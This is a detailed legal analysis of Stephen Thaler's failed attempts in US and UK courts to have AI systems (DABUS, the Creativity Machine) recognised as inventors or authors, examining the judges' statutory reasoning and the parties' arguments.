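*Mohamad* did not concern machines, but Stark considered its reasoning directly applicable and noted that another appeals court had used it in deciding that an animal is not an "individual". He was right about ordinary usage, since a word that means "a single human being" excludes software as well as companies. The Dictionary Act gives his reading less support, because it lists only organisations and nothing resembling a machine.

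Stark then checked whether the rest of the Patent Act fitted this reading. The Act refers to the inventor as "himself or herself" and never as "itself". It also requires the inventor to declare that he or she believes himself or herself to be the original inventor. Stark observed that nothing in the file showed that an AI system could have beliefs, and that Thaler had signed the statements himself, but he did not decide whether such a system can have them.

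The oath is the weakest part of this reasoning. Abbott pointed out that the Act still treats dead and incapacitated people as inventors although they sign nothing, so being an inventor cannot require the ability to swear an oath. But the exception did little to help his argument because, as Rasheed and colleagues had already noted, it applies to an "individual" who is dead, incapacitated or missing, and so depends on the same word.

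Finally, Stark cited two of the Federal Circuit's own rulings, one from 1993 about a company and one from 2013 about a state, which said that only natural persons can be inventors. He wrote that their reasoning had not depended on companies and states being collective bodies. He also left out the Office's argument about minds, which makes his ruling harder to overturn with better technology. Even if somebody proved that a machine can form a complete idea of an invention, the machine would still not be an individual.

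### Thaler's counterarguments

Thaler's lawyers had several replies to this reading, some of them better than the opinion suggests. The most direct was that "individual" can have a wider meaning, and Abbott found a dictionary that allows it to mean a thing. He also cited *Yates v. United States* (2015), in which the Supreme Court decided that a fish was not a "tangible object" under a law about destroying records. He reasoned that if context can exclude a fish from the class of tangible objects, it can also override the usual meaning of "individual". Stark agreed that context matters and said he had considered it, but in his view the context of the Patent Act confirmed the usual meaning.

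Abbott could also point to two cases in which courts had read "individual" more widely. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the word included corporations, and in *Ashford University v. Secretary of Veterans Affairs* (2020), the Federal Circuit did the same for a law on veterans' benefits. Stark discussed neither case. Rasheed and colleagues replied that *Ashford* depended on the design of the benefits system and on a strong presumption that people can challenge official decisions in court. They added that the Federal Circuit had already refused to count companies as individuals under the Patent Act. The two cases show that courts can depart from the word's ordinary meaning. But both extended it to organisations of people, so Thaler needed a larger step than either court had taken, with less support in the statute.

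Thaler also relied on section 101 of the Act, under which "whoever" invents something new and useful may obtain a patent. Elsewhere in the Act, "whoever" includes companies, for instance when they infringe a patent. Stark replied that section 101 makes a patent subject to the Act's other requirements, including the definition of an inventor, and that a company's ability to infringe a patent has no bearing on who can invent.

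The Office weakened its own position in 2020 by writing that "whoever" suggests a natural person. That is hard to defend because the Dictionary Act says the opposite, and the Office's lawyers had largely dropped the argument by the time of the appeal. Abbott called the change a sign that the statute's meaning was less plain than the Office claimed. But he overstated the change when he wrote that the Office had also played down the pronouns. The footnote he cited plays down only "whoever", and the same brief relies heavily on "himself or herself".

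Thaler's best textual argument came from section 103, which provides that "the manner in which the invention was made" shall not prevent a patent. Refusing a patent because a machine made the invention looks like a refusal based on how it was made. Abbott complained that the Office had not tried to answer this argument, but Stark did answer it. Section 103 deals with whether an invention is obvious, and Congress included the sentence to make clear that an inventor does not need a "flash of creative genius". Somebody who finds a new drug by routinely testing a thousand compounds can still patent it. The sentence concerns how the inventor worked, and it cannot override a separate rule about who may be an inventor.

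Much of Thaler's case concerned the purpose of patents. The US Constitution empowers Congress to promote "the progress of science and the useful arts", and Thaler argued that patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage people to build inventive machines and publish what the machines found. Abbott relied on *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), in which the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium and refused to exclude inventions merely because Congress had not foreseen them. But that decision was about what people can patent, and the Court was interpreting broad words such as "manufacture". Stark called Thaler's claims about incentives speculative and said that a court cannot put a general purpose above the words Congress chose.

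Courts prefer to read a law in a way that avoids serious doubt about whether it is constitutional. Abbott argued that a ban on AI inventors raised such doubt because it would hold back the progress the Constitution aims to promote. Stark answered that the Constitution gives Congress a power, which Congress used by passing the Patent Act, and that Thaler had not argued that a human-only rule was unconstitutional. The preference also applies only to ambiguous laws, and Stark found no ambiguity in the Act.

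The same finding defeated Abbott's argument about new technology. In a 1975 copyright case about whether a restaurant that played a radio was "performing" the music, the Supreme Court said that when technology makes a law's words ambiguous, courts should follow the law's basic purpose. Abbott wanted the same approach for "inventor". But software is clearly not a human being, whereas it was unclear whether playing a radio in a restaurant counted as performing. Abbott's case would have been stronger before 2011, when the Act did not yet define an inventor as an individual.

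Thaler also mentioned that South Africa had granted him a patent. Stark replied that its patent office had not been interpreting the American Act.

### Inventions made with AI help

Stark wrote that the Federal Circuit was not deciding whether humans can patent inventions they make with the assistance of AI. That question did not arise because Thaler maintained that he had contributed nothing to the conception of the beacon or the container. The Office did not challenge this for the purposes of the lawsuit, although it had never made a finding about who or what had made the inventions.

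The USPTO had told Thaler in December 2019 that he might still get his patents if he asked to replace DABUS with a person who had used it as a tool and had contributed to the conception. But he would have had to say that a human had contributed, which would have ended the test case. Later USPTO guidance addressed how much a person must contribute.

### The Supreme Court declines the case

The Federal Circuit refused to rehear the appeal on 20 October 2022, and Thaler petitioned the Supreme Court on 17 March 2023. The docket of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2023) lists three outside briefs, all supporting him, according to Managing IP's *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision*. In one, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and three other academics warned that the ruling put billions of dollars of investment at risk, as Brittain reports in *US Supreme Court rejects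 computer scientist's lawsuit over AI-generated inventions*.

The government waived its right to respond to Thaler's petition. The Supreme Court ordinarily asks for a response before it takes a case, and the docket shows no such request, so the justices probably had little interest in the petition. They denied it on 24 April 2023.

McCarter & English's *End of Line Supreme Court Deletes AI Inventorship* concluded that the Supreme Court's refusal to hear Thaler's case essentially closed the American courts to the question. That seems right in practice. The Supreme Court often takes a case because appeals courts disagree, but almost all patent appeals go to the Federal Circuit, so such a disagreement is unlikely. Anyone who wants a machine to count as an inventor in the United States now has to persuade Congress to change the definition.

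## Why did the United States refuse the copyright?

The Copyright Act of 1976 protects "original works of authorship" but does not define an author, whereas a definition of "inventor" decided Thaler's patent case. The courts therefore had to work out from the rest of the Act whether an author must be human. The Copyright Office had already told Thaler three times that an author must be. Judge Beryl Howell reached the same conclusion in 2023, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed in 2025.

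### The application and the refusals

*A Recent Entrance to Paradise* shows railway tracks running through an archway among green and purple plants. In his petition to the Supreme Court, Abbott wrote that the picture would undoubtedly have qualified for copyright if Thaler had made it himself without a computer. He was very likely right, since American law requires only a little creativity, but the dispute was about who or what had supplied that creativity.

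On the copyright application, Thaler described the Creativity Machine's contribution as "2-D artwork, Created autonomously by machine". In a note to the Copyright Office, he asked to register the picture as a work made for hire belonging to the machine's owner. Under the work-made-for-hire rule, an employer is the author of what its staff create, and a client is the author of some works it commissions under a signed agreement.

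The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Copyright in AI-Created Works, Says Copyright Office* reprints much of the Office's final refusal, which confirms 3 November 2018 as the date of the application. Some later accounts give the date as May 2019, probably because of a mistake in the D.C. Circuit's opinion.

The Office first refused on 12 August 2019, because "a human being did not create the work". In September, Thaler asked it to reconsider. He agreed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship", but argued that requiring human authorship was unconstitutional and had no basis in the Act or in case law. He wrote that judicial opinions "from the Gilded Age" could not settle whether computer-generated works have copyright today. The Office refused again on 30 March 2020, and its Review Board issued the final refusal on 14 February 2022.

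The Board told Thaler that he could either show that a human had authored the picture or persuade it to abandon a century of case law, and he had tried only the second. The Board knew of no American court that had ruled on AI authorship, so it relied on cases about a book attributed to spirits, photographs taken by a monkey, and a garden. It also cited Judge Brinkema's ruling against him in the Virginia patent case.

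### Judge Howell's ruling

Thaler sued the Office and its head, Shira Perlmutter, under the Administrative Procedure Act, as he had in Virginia, so the court could review only the file that the Office had seen. He argued at length that the copyright had passed from the machine to him, by employment or by the property rule of accession. Howell replied that this "put the cart before the horse". Registration only confirms an existing copyright, so Thaler had nothing to acquire if none arose when the machine produced the picture.

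Howell relied on *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), in which the Supreme Court held that a photograph of Oscar Wilde could be copyrighted even though a camera had produced it mechanically. The Court reasoned that the photographer had first formed the image in his mind and then carried it out by posing the sitter, choosing the costume and arranging the light. Howell called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright" and concluded that copyright can cover work made with any new tool as long as a person controls the result.

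*Sarony* does not quite establish that, because the case involved a human photographer and the Court had no reason to decide what happens without one. It still weakens Thaler's case, because the Court found authorship in the photographer's decisions, and Thaler had told the Office that no human had made the picture in that way.

Howell also relied on the Copyright Act of 1909, which allowed a "person" to secure copyright for "his work". A congressional report says that the 1976 Act kept the older standard of authorship "without change". The word "person" is weak evidence by itself, since in American statutes it usually includes companies. The history is better evidence that Congress did not intend to widen who could count as an author in 1976.

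The cases about non-human creators are more instructive. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that a book could have copyright even though its publishers attributed it to celestial beings, because people had chosen the questions for the beings and had selected and arranged the answers. The Seventh Circuit in Chicago refused copyright in a garden because natural forces had determined most of its form, even though a person had planned the planting. The garden case is closer to Thaler's account of his picture, in which he set up a process and let it run. In a case over photographs that a macaque took of itself, the court decided only that an animal cannot sue under the Copyright Act. None of these cases involved a machine, but Thaler could not cite any decision that recognised copyright in a work with a non-human origin.

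In court, Thaler changed his account, saying that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI" and that the machine was entirely under his control. Howell refused to consider this because it contradicted what he had told the Office and he had never tried to correct the file. His new account is also hard to reconcile with his statement to Mayer Brown in 2026 that he had not prompted the system.

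She acknowledged that other cases would raise harder questions, such as how much a person must contribute to be the author of an AI-generated image. She did not have to answer them on the facts Thaler had given the Office.

### How the D.C. Circuit read the Copyright Act

The D.C. Circuit heard the appeal in September 2024 and ruled on 18 March 2025. Millett, who wrote the opinion, relied much less on *Sarony* than Howell had and focused on the wording of the Act. She went through the clauses that mention authors and asked whether each would make sense if the author were a machine.

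Millett began with ownership. Under the Copyright Act, a copyright "vests initially in the author", which means that the author owns it from the moment the work exists. A machine cannot own property, so Millett reasoned that it cannot be an author. This is a difficulty for Thaler, because the copyright has to belong to the author before it can pass to anybody else.

The next clause ties the length of a copyright to the author's life, and the Office records authors' deaths so that people can tell when copyrights expire. A machine has no life in this sense. But the Act gives works made for hire a fixed term of 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first. Millett thought these terms also roughly matched a human lifespan. They still show that a copyright's length need not depend on anyone's death, so this clause supports her argument less than the first does.

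The third reason concerned inheritance. Authors who have transferred their copyright can cancel the transfer after a certain time, and if they die first, this right passes to their widow or widower, children or grandchildren. Machines have no such relatives. They also cannot provide the owner's signature that the Act requires for any transfer of copyright.

Millett's point about nationality is the weakest. The Act protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality or domicile, and she observed that a machine has neither. But that clause makes nationality irrelevant, so it is an odd reason to require an author to have one.

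Millett then turned to the Act's definition of a joint work, which requires that its authors intend to merge their contributions into a single whole. "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything," she wrote, without citing evidence. The Patent Office had made a similar assumption in 2020, and Judge Stark left it out of his patent ruling. Millett's conclusion did not depend on it either, because her arguments from the Act's other provisions would hold even if a machine could have intentions.

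Finally, she looked at how the Act treats machines. It defines a computer program as a set of instructions used to "bring about a certain result", and it assumes that a machine has an owner who may have it serviced and repaired. Wherever the Act mentions machines, they are things people use to make, copy or display works. If a machine could also be an author, the word "machine" would refer to both the creator and the tool.

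Millett accepted that none of these clauses sets a condition that every author must meet. Many authors have no children. In the nineteenth century, married women wrote books that had copyright even though the law did not allow them to own it. That example is hard to reconcile with her first argument, in which she treated the inability to own property as enough to rule out an author. In the end, she relied on the clauses taken together. A human being has all the attributes that the Act gives to authors, while reading "machine" for "author" would make the Act refer to a machine's widow, nationality and death.

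Together, the clauses are good evidence that Congress had people in mind. They don't show that it meant to exclude everything else, because Congress would have written much the same clauses if it had never thought about machines. Millett's historical argument supplies some of the missing evidence.

In 1966 the Copyright Office told Congress that the crucial question about computer-made works was whether a human was basically the author and the computer "merely" an assisting instrument. The Office's 1973 manual said that a work must owe its origin to "a human agent". In 1974 Congress set up a commission on new technology and copyright, whose final report compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter and called it "an inert instrument". Millett inferred that "author" already had a settled meaning when Congress passed the Act in 1976, and that Congress had adopted that meaning.

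The commission published that report in 1978, two years too late to influence the Act. Millett answered that it reflected what people already thought in 1976, and that no member had suggested at the commission's earlier meetings that a computer could be an author. The report's reasoning also depended on the factual claim that a computer does only what somebody directs it to do, which Thaler denies is true of his machine. The history therefore shows that Congress knew about computers and regarded them as tools, but not that it considered and rejected authorship by a machine that creates unaided.

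Abbott (2026), in *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, objected to drawing any conclusion from what Congress left unsaid. He noted that in 1989 the Supreme Court refused to assume that Congress had silently adopted older rulings on the word "employee" when it passed the 1976 Copyright Act. He also cited *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which requires courts to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. His first point has some force, but the second has little because Millett interpreted the Act herself and used the Copyright Office's old statements only as evidence of what "author" meant in 1976.

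Thaler's remaining argument, about policy, was that the human-authorship requirement would discourage people from building and using creative machines. Millett replied that machines do not respond to economic incentives, and that people can still get copyright in works they make with AI as long as a human is the author. This leaves out works with no human contribution, which were the ones Thaler cared about. Millett acknowledged that people might one day build machines that do respond to incentives, and mentioned the android Data from *Star Trek*, who writes poetry. She thought it was up to Congress to deal with such machines when they exist.

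### Why the Creativity Machine was not an employee

Thaler's best argument that an author need not be human was that the law already treats companies as authors. A film studio is legally the author of what its employees create, and courts have treated employers that way for more than a century. If a company with no mind or body can be an author, Abbott argued, the Copyright Act cannot limit authorship to human beings. He also argued that the Creativity Machine had acted as Thaler's employee, which would make Thaler the author.

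The Review Board rejected the work-made-for-hire argument for two reasons. First, a work made for hire requires a binding contract, either of employment or for the particular work, and a machine cannot enter into one. Second, the rule determines who owns a work, not whether it can be copyrighted. Howell added that the Act describes an employee's work as within the scope of "his or her" employment.

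The Act says the employer "is considered the author", and Millett answered that "considered" means the law moves the author's position from the human creator to the employer at the moment of creation. A studio can be considered the author of a script only because a screenwriter wrote it. The Act protects only works of authorship, and if authorship means human creation, a work made for hire must also have a human creator. That step assumes her earlier conclusion about the meaning of "author", so the work-for-hire rule is not independent support for it.

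Millett went too far when she wrote that Congress had carefully avoided using "author" by itself for anything non-human. In his reply brief, Abbott pointed to the Act's definition of a "United States work", which plainly uses the word for companies when it refers to authors that are "legal entities with headquarters in" the country. But this does not show that the Creativity Machine can be an author. These companies are authors because people worked for them, and the machine is not a legal entity.

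Abbott's other example was the Act's first definition, under which an anonymous work is one whose copies identify "no natural person" as the author. Crouch (2026), in *“Anonymous Work” and the AI Author Fight*, asked why Congress would need such a category if it assumed that every author was a natural person. It would still need one because a novel published without a name has a human author. The definition deals with what a publisher prints on the cover, so Congress is unlikely to have used it to introduce machine authors.

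### What the court did not decide

Thaler also argued on appeal that he was the author himself, because he had made and used the Creativity Machine. This could have been his strongest claim, since it required no change to the meaning of "author". He would have been claiming a work he made with a machine, as Sarony did with his camera. The D.C. Circuit did not consider the argument. Howell had ruled that Thaler gave it up before the Office, and Thaler's opening brief challenged that ruling in a single sentence, calling it "based on a misunderstanding of the record below". Millett held that such a bare assertion does not preserve an argument.

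Abbott later said that Thaler had never denied all human involvement, only "traditional" authorship. Thaler's first request for reconsideration partly supports this, because in it he told the Office that he was the machine's user and programmer. But he said this to explain why he should own the copyright, and he still named the machine as the author. He also had a tactical reason not to claim authorship. If the Office had accepted him as the author, it could have registered the picture without ruling on whether a machine could be an author.

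Both sides had also raised the Constitution, which empowers Congress to give "authors" exclusive rights in their "writings" for a limited time. Thaler had told the Office that the human-authorship requirement was unconstitutional, while the Office argued in court that the Constitution itself requires a human author. Millett did not address the Office's argument because the Act was enough to decide the case. The argument matters for any future reform, because Congress can remove the requirement by amending the Act only if the Constitution does not also impose it.

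### The petition to the Supreme Court

After the D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case, Thaler petitioned the Supreme Court on 9 October 2025. In the petition, Abbott accused the Copyright Office of judging how a work was made instead of the work itself. He relied on *Star Athletica v. Varsity Brands* (2017), a case about the decoration on cheerleading uniforms, in which the Court refused to consider the designer's "methods, purposes, and reasons". Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, replied for the government that the Court had been addressing a different question, which was whether a decoration can be separated from a useful object. They were right, because nobody in *Star Athletica* doubted that the designs had human authors.

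Abbott also argued that the Office's rule, if applied consistently, would end copyright in photography. Courts protect lucky photographs, and Abbott wrote that Thaler would be the author of every picture if he spent all day taking them at random. He also cited a 1951 decision in which an appeals court said that a copyist whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may adopt the accidental result as his own. These are good arguments that an author's control need not be complete, but they support treating the person who operates a device as the author, and Thaler had named the device itself as the author. Sauer and colleagues likewise noted that none of the photography cases involved a camera listed as the sole author.

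The petition also repeated the accession argument. Sauer and colleagues answered that owning the machine might give Thaler the physical copies it produces, but that the Act treats owning an object as separate from owning the copyright in it. Someone who buys a painting does not acquire the right to sell prints of it. No American court had answered the accession argument as directly. Howell had found that there was no copyright to pass on, and the D.C. Circuit did not discuss the theory in detail.

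The government at first waived its right to respond, as it had in the patent case. Two days later, on 30 October, Thaler's lawyers asked the Court to wait for two other cases, *Blanche v. Perlmutter* and *Trump v. Slaughter*, in their *Request to Hold Petition for Certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The first case concerned whether Perlmutter could stay on as head of the Copyright Office after the White House dismissed her in May. According to Illusion of More's *Thaler Asks the Court to Make Copyright Policy*, the lawyers wrote that her dismissal appeared to be related to her position on AI and copyright. Sauer and colleagues replied that the Review Board had refused the picture in February 2022, years before either dispute began, so neither could affect whether that refusal was lawful.

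Two outside briefs supported Thaler. In *Brief of Amici Curiae*, Yanisky-Ravid, Lessig and colleagues (2025) argued on behalf of fourteen professors, researchers and attorneys that refusing copyright to AI-generated works would damage the creative industries and fall hardest on small businesses and individual artists, and that the Office's guidance was too vague to follow. Much of their evidence concerned people who use AI in their work, whom the D.C. Circuit had not excluded from copyright. Their figure that over 80% of users had brought AI into their creative work came from an AI audio company's study of its own customers. Schlafly (2025) represented two conservative groups, Phyllis Schlafly Eagles and the Eagle Forum Education & Legal Defense Fund, in *Brief of Amici Curiae*. The Court did not accept a brief by Bishop (2026), *Brief of Professor Lea Bishop as Amicus Curiae*, which supported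 neither side.

The Supreme Court's docket shows that on 26 November the Court asked the government to respond after all, which it had not done in the patent case. A single justice can prompt such a request, so it suggests that at least one justice was interested in the petition, but not that the petition was close to succeeding.

The government's response, filed on 23 January 2026, tried to present the case as narrow. Abbott's question had covered AI output in general, while Sauer and colleagues asked only whether the Copyright Office could refuse an image "for which no human author had been identified". Crouch (2026), in *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case*, called this a strategic reframing that left open the harder questions about human and AI collaboration. The narrower question also matched the case record. The government added that no appeals court had ruled the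 other way, and that the Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material.

Abbott replied on 9 February that the Office makes applicants disclaim the AI-generated parts of such works, so the registrations do not cover those parts. He cited two people who had prompted an image generator hundreds of times and still failed to get copyright in the images. He also urged the Court not to wait for the appeals courts to disagree, because Britain and China already protected some AI-generated works.

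But the examples weakened his claim that the Court should take his case. In his petition, Thaler had called it an ideal case because there were no factual disputes and he had "specifically disclaimed a traditional authorial contribution". In his reply, he asked the Court to also consider his indirect contributions, including building and using the system. The lower courts had refused to examine those contributions, so the justices would have had no findings about them to review. A person who had written hundreds of prompts and claimed to be the author would have brought them a much better case.

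### What the denial means

The justices considered the petition at their conference on 27 February and denied it on 2 March 2026 without giving reasons. The Supreme Court has therefore not held that AI-generated works cannot have copyright.

The D.C. Circuit's decision still binds the federal trial court in Washington and later panels of the D.C. Circuit. Other appeals courts may follow it but do not have to. Copyright appeals, unlike patent appeals, go to regional courts across the country, and applicants can challenge the Copyright Office outside Washington, as the artist Jason Allen has done in Colorado. Two appeals courts could therefore disagree about AI authorship, which would give the Supreme Court a reason to take up the question.

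That is unlikely to happen soon in a case where a machine is named as the sole author. The Seventh Circuit had already written in the garden case that authors must be human, and the Ninth Circuit has strongly implied it. The Copyright Office also applies the rule to applicants nationwide.

*Human Authors at the Center of Copyright?*, a comment on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, welcomed the D.C. Circuit's ruling but predicted that it would have little practical effect. Anyone who uses an AI system can avoid Thaler's problem by naming a human author, though the Copyright Office may then ask what that person contributed. Thaler could in principle reapply, naming himself as the author of the picture, since no court has decided whether he was, but he would first have to explain why he had told the Office that a machine created it autonomously.

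## Why did Britain refuse the patents, and why could Thaler not name himself later?

Britain refused the patents because the Patents Act 1977 allows only a human being to be an inventor, and Thaler insisted that no human had invented the container or the beacon. Every official and judge who heard the first case agreed that DABUS could not be an inventor, but one appeal judge would have let the applications go ahead with no inventor named. After losing in the Supreme Court, Thaler named himself as the inventor on a related application. He lost again because he still maintained that DABUS had made the invention.

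### What the Patents Act requires

Under section 7 of the Act anybody may apply for a patent, but the patent office may grant it only to someone in one of these groups:

- (a) the inventor, defined as "the actual deviser of the invention";
- (b) a person who already had the right to the invention when the inventor made it, because of a rule of law or an earlier agreement, usually the inventor's employer;
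- (c) a successor to anyone in the other groups, such as a company that buys the right from the inventor.

The list ends with the words "and to no other person". The law presumes that the applicant belongs to one of the groups unless somebody shows otherwise.

Section 13 gives inventors the right to be named on the patent and requires applicants to file a statement of inventorship on Form 7. Thaler had sixteen months from filing each application to supply a valid statement. Much of the litigation was about how far the office could use section 13's paperwork requirement to enforce section 7's rules on who is entitled to a patent.

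### From the patent office to the Supreme Court

In 2019, Huw Jones decided the case for the UK Intellectual Property Office. He accepted that DABUS had created the inventions, but ruled that it could not legally be their inventor because it was not a person. Even if it could, Thaler had not shown how any right had passed from the machine to him. The Law Gazette quotes Jones as saying that even a corporate body cannot be an inventor. According to CMS Law-Now's *UK Intellectual Property Office finds that patent law does not cater for inventions created by AI* (2020), he thought that Parliament might need to change the law, and that nobody should "shoehorn" such inventions into the existing Act.

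Mr Justice Marcus Smith heard Thaler's appeal in the High Court on 15 July 2020 and dismissed it on 21 September, as NIPC Law's *Thaler v The Comptroller* (2020) reported. He said Thaler's claim to be entitled to the patents was hopeless. He also said that Thaler could perhaps have claimed them as the inventor, but had chosen not to.

Exactly a year later, Thaler lost again in the Court of Appeal's *Thaler v Comptroller* (2021), with Lord Justice Arnold and Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing in the majority and Lord Justice Birss dissenting. But Birss and Arnold rejected one of Smith's arguments, that the requirement for an "inventive step" suggests a human mind at work. They replied that the test for an inventive step is what a hypothetical skilled person would find obvious. The inventor's thought process is irrelevant, and many inventors think their own inventions were obvious.

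Five UK Supreme Court judges heard the final appeal on 2 March 2023 and dismissed it unanimously on 20 December. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, stressed that the court was interpreting the 1977 Act, not deciding whether AI-generated inventions ought to be patentable. The court assumed Thaler's account of DABUS was correct and considered three questions: whether DABUS could be an inventor, whether owning DABUS entitled Thaler to the patents, and whether the office could treat his applications as withdrawn.

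### Could DABUS be an inventor?

Thaler's lawyers pointed out that the definition of an inventor, "the actual deviser", does not mention a person. They accepted that Parliament had assumed in 1977 that inventors would be people, but argued that it had not made this a rule. This is a serious argument, and it could also be made about the clauses on authors in the American Copyright Act.

In the Court of Appeal, Arnold read the Act as a whole and concluded that an inventor must be a person. The list in section 7 starts with the inventor and ends by excluding every "other person", which implies that the inventor is a person too. A clause about leaked inventions implies the same by referring to information obtained "from the inventor or from any other person". The inventor also has a right to be named on the patent, and a machine cannot have rights.

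Birss found a better answer in history. From 1623 English patents went to the "true and first inventor", a phrase that included merchants who had only brought someone else's invention into the country. When Parliament wanted to credit the person who had the idea, in the Patents Act 1949, it called that person the "actual deviser". The 1977 Act kept that phrase but no longer counted importers as inventors. The word "actual" therefore distinguished the person who devised an invention from the person who imported it, and the definition did not need to mention persons because only persons were being considered. This mattered to Birss because, he wrote, if a machine could be an actual deviser, it would be hard to say that the other clauses did more than assume a human inventor.

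Kitchin, writing for the UK Supreme Court, held that the Act permits "only one interpretation": an inventor must be a natural person. He relied partly on a 2007 ruling in which Lord Hoffmann described the inventor as the natural person who came up with the inventive concept. That ruling is weak support because it arose from a dispute between rival claimants, and the question of a machine inventor did not come up. But it let Kitchin be more precise than the appeal judges, who had mostly written "person", which in law can include a company.

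Kitchin was also careful to call DABUS's output "technical advances". He read "the invention" in section 7 as always meaning something that a person devised. If Thaler's account was true, there was no invention in the Act's sense, and nobody could have a patent on the container or the beacon.

### The cow and the calf

Thaler still needed a reason why the patents should go to him. In 2019 he had described himself as DABUS's "assignee", as he did in the United States, but he later dropped that claim in Britain. Because DABUS was not his employee, he had to rely on group (b) in section 7, which refers to a "rule of law", and the rule he chose was accession.

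In his eighteenth-century *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, William Blackstone described the doctrine of accession, which he traced to Roman law. Under this doctrine, the owner of a cow also owns its calf, and the owner of a piece of cloth keeps it after somebody else embroiders it. But a person who turns another's grapes into wine owns the wine and only has to pay for the grapes. Thaler argued that he owned the container and the beacon just as the owner of a cow owns its calf, because he owned DABUS, had designed it to produce inventions, and was the first to possess what it produced.

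In the Court of Appeal, Arnold rejected the argument, though it has some appeal because nobody else had an obviously better claim. He reasoned that the rule exists because ownership of physical things rests on exclusive possession. A farmer who controls a cow will normally control its newborn calf too, and loses the calf if a neighbour takes it. But any number of people can use an idea for a food container at once, even if the machine is kept locked up. For this reason English law does not treat information as property, even when it is secret.

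Arnold illustrated the difference with a Queensland case from 1978. A man had crept into an orchard, stolen four twigs from a valuable new variety of nectarine, and grafted them to grow his own trees. The court made him hand over the wood because he had taken a trade secret, not because the grower owned the genetic information in the twigs.

Abbott, who argued this part of the appeal, admitted that he knew of no case in which a court had applied accession to something intangible. He also accepted that the doctrine sometimes clearly fails. If someone takes a photograph with another person's digital camera, the copyright may belong to the photographer, but not to the camera's owner. Birss suggested from the bench that the legend of St Columba might be a precedent. In the legend, Columba secretly copied an abbot's psalter, and the king gave the copy to the abbot, saying "to every cow her calf,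 and accordingly to every book its copy". Arnold thought the king was only drawing an analogy, and an imperfect one, because a physical book does not produce the text written in it.

In the UK Supreme Court, Thaler's lawyers argued that the Act treats inventions as property, since an employee's invention may "belong" to the employer. Kitchin replied that what belongs to the employer is the right to apply for a patent. The Act creates that right, which starts with a human inventor. He saw "no principled basis" for extending accession, the doctrine by which a cow's owner also owns her calf, to inventions.

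The stronger reason to reject accession is that Thaler would have to take over the machine's right to the invention, and the machine never had one. The contrast between physical things and ideas does not settle the matter by itself, because Parliament has already made the right to an invention pass automatically to employers without anybody handing over an object.

Birss was less sure. He imagined a burglar who breaks into Thaler's office, reads DABUS's description of an invention and patents it in his own name. Thaler could sue the burglar for breach of confidence, and Birss thought it would be odd if a court could find for Thaler in that case but could not hold that he had the better claim to the patent. He wrote that a judge could recognise a new rule for a new situation, but did not decide whether one should. The example does show that Thaler deserves some protection against thieves,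 but not that he deserves a patent, which he could also use against honest competitors.

### Birss's dissent

In the Court of Appeal, Birss agreed that DABUS was not an inventor but would have let the applications proceed, because Thaler had filled in the form honestly and it was not the office's job to judge his answers. His dissent did not depend on accession being good law. He opened by calling the case "an object lesson in the risks of advocacy being distracted by glamour". Both sides had argued about artificial intelligence, and neither had looked up the history of the section that decided the result.

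Under the 1949 Act, an applicant who was not the inventor had to name the inventor and file that person's written assent. Companies complained that they could not always tell which of their staff had contributed, and that an honest mistake could lose them the patent. In 1970 the Banks Committee, which was reviewing the patent system, accepted the complaint. It noted that the office could not check these declarations, and recommended that applicants should only have to name whoever they believed to be the inventor. Birss read section 13 as Parliament's adoption of that advice, which would explain why an applicant has to name only the person he or she "believes" to be the inventor.

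He also relied on a 1987 ruling about a Japanese company, Nippon Piston Ring. The judge had explained that the words "by assignment" are enough to show how an applicant acquired the right, and that the office need not be satisfied that the claim is good. The statement exists to inform the public, so that anyone who thinks they have a better right can come forward.

The rest of the Act is consistent with this reading. The office can decide who is entitled to a patent only when a rival claimant asks it to. After a patent is granted, only someone who has already established a better right can have it revoked for lack of entitlement, normally within two years. Members of the public may write to the office before it grants a patent, but only about whether the invention is patentable. Birss reasoned that if the office could refuse Thaler's applications because he was not entitled to the patents,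 it would be settling a dispute that nobody had brought.

On this view Thaler had done everything section 13 required. He believed that there was no human inventor and had said so, which meant only that the office had no name to print on the patent. He had also indicated how his right arose. The rule of law he relied on might not exist, but it would give him the patents if it did, and that was enough for the form. Birss accepted that nobody might ever test Thaler's claim, and said that Parliament had deliberately chosen this consequence.

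Birss's most awkward point for the office was that if Thaler had written his own name on the form, the office would have taken it at face value and granted the patents.

### The answer to Birss

Laing and Arnold accepted most of this history. They agreed that no one should lose a patent over an honest mistake and that the office should not investigate the facts. But in the Court of Appeal Laing distinguished between an applicant who cannot tell which person made the invention and one who asserts that no person did. The second applicant's own form shows that section 7 cannot apply. Arnold called Thaler's answer "a legal impossibility" and thought it irrelevant that Thaler sincerely believed it.

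Neither judge had to check any facts to say this, because both took everything on the form as true. Arnold added that pure questions of law should be decided before the office grants a patent. He took this from a 2006 ruling in which the Court of Appeal accepted a submission by Birss, then the patent office's barrister.

Kitchin sided with the majority. He said section 13 deliberately sets a low bar because the office lacks the resources to investigate every claim, but that the office may still reject a statement that is "obviously defective or insufficient". Nippon Piston Ring had lost its case because it had not indicated how it acquired the inventors' rights. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys had intervened in support of Birss, but the UK Supreme Court dealt with Birss's conclusion in a few lines. Kitchin wrote that nothing in the history made him doubt his reading of the Act,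 and did not discuss that history in detail.

The judges disagreed about what the office must accept without checking. They all thought it could reject a claim by C that rested on A having assigned the rights to B, since that assignment, even if real, would not entitle C to the patent. Thaler's account would entitle him to the patents if the law gave machine owners their machines' inventions. Birss would have had the office accept that rule without checking it, as it does with facts. The majority held that the office can check the law itself.

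The majority has the better argument, because under Birss's approach an applicant could satisfy the section by sincerely relying on a legal rule that does not exist. But his point about honesty went unanswered and came up again in Thaler's next case.

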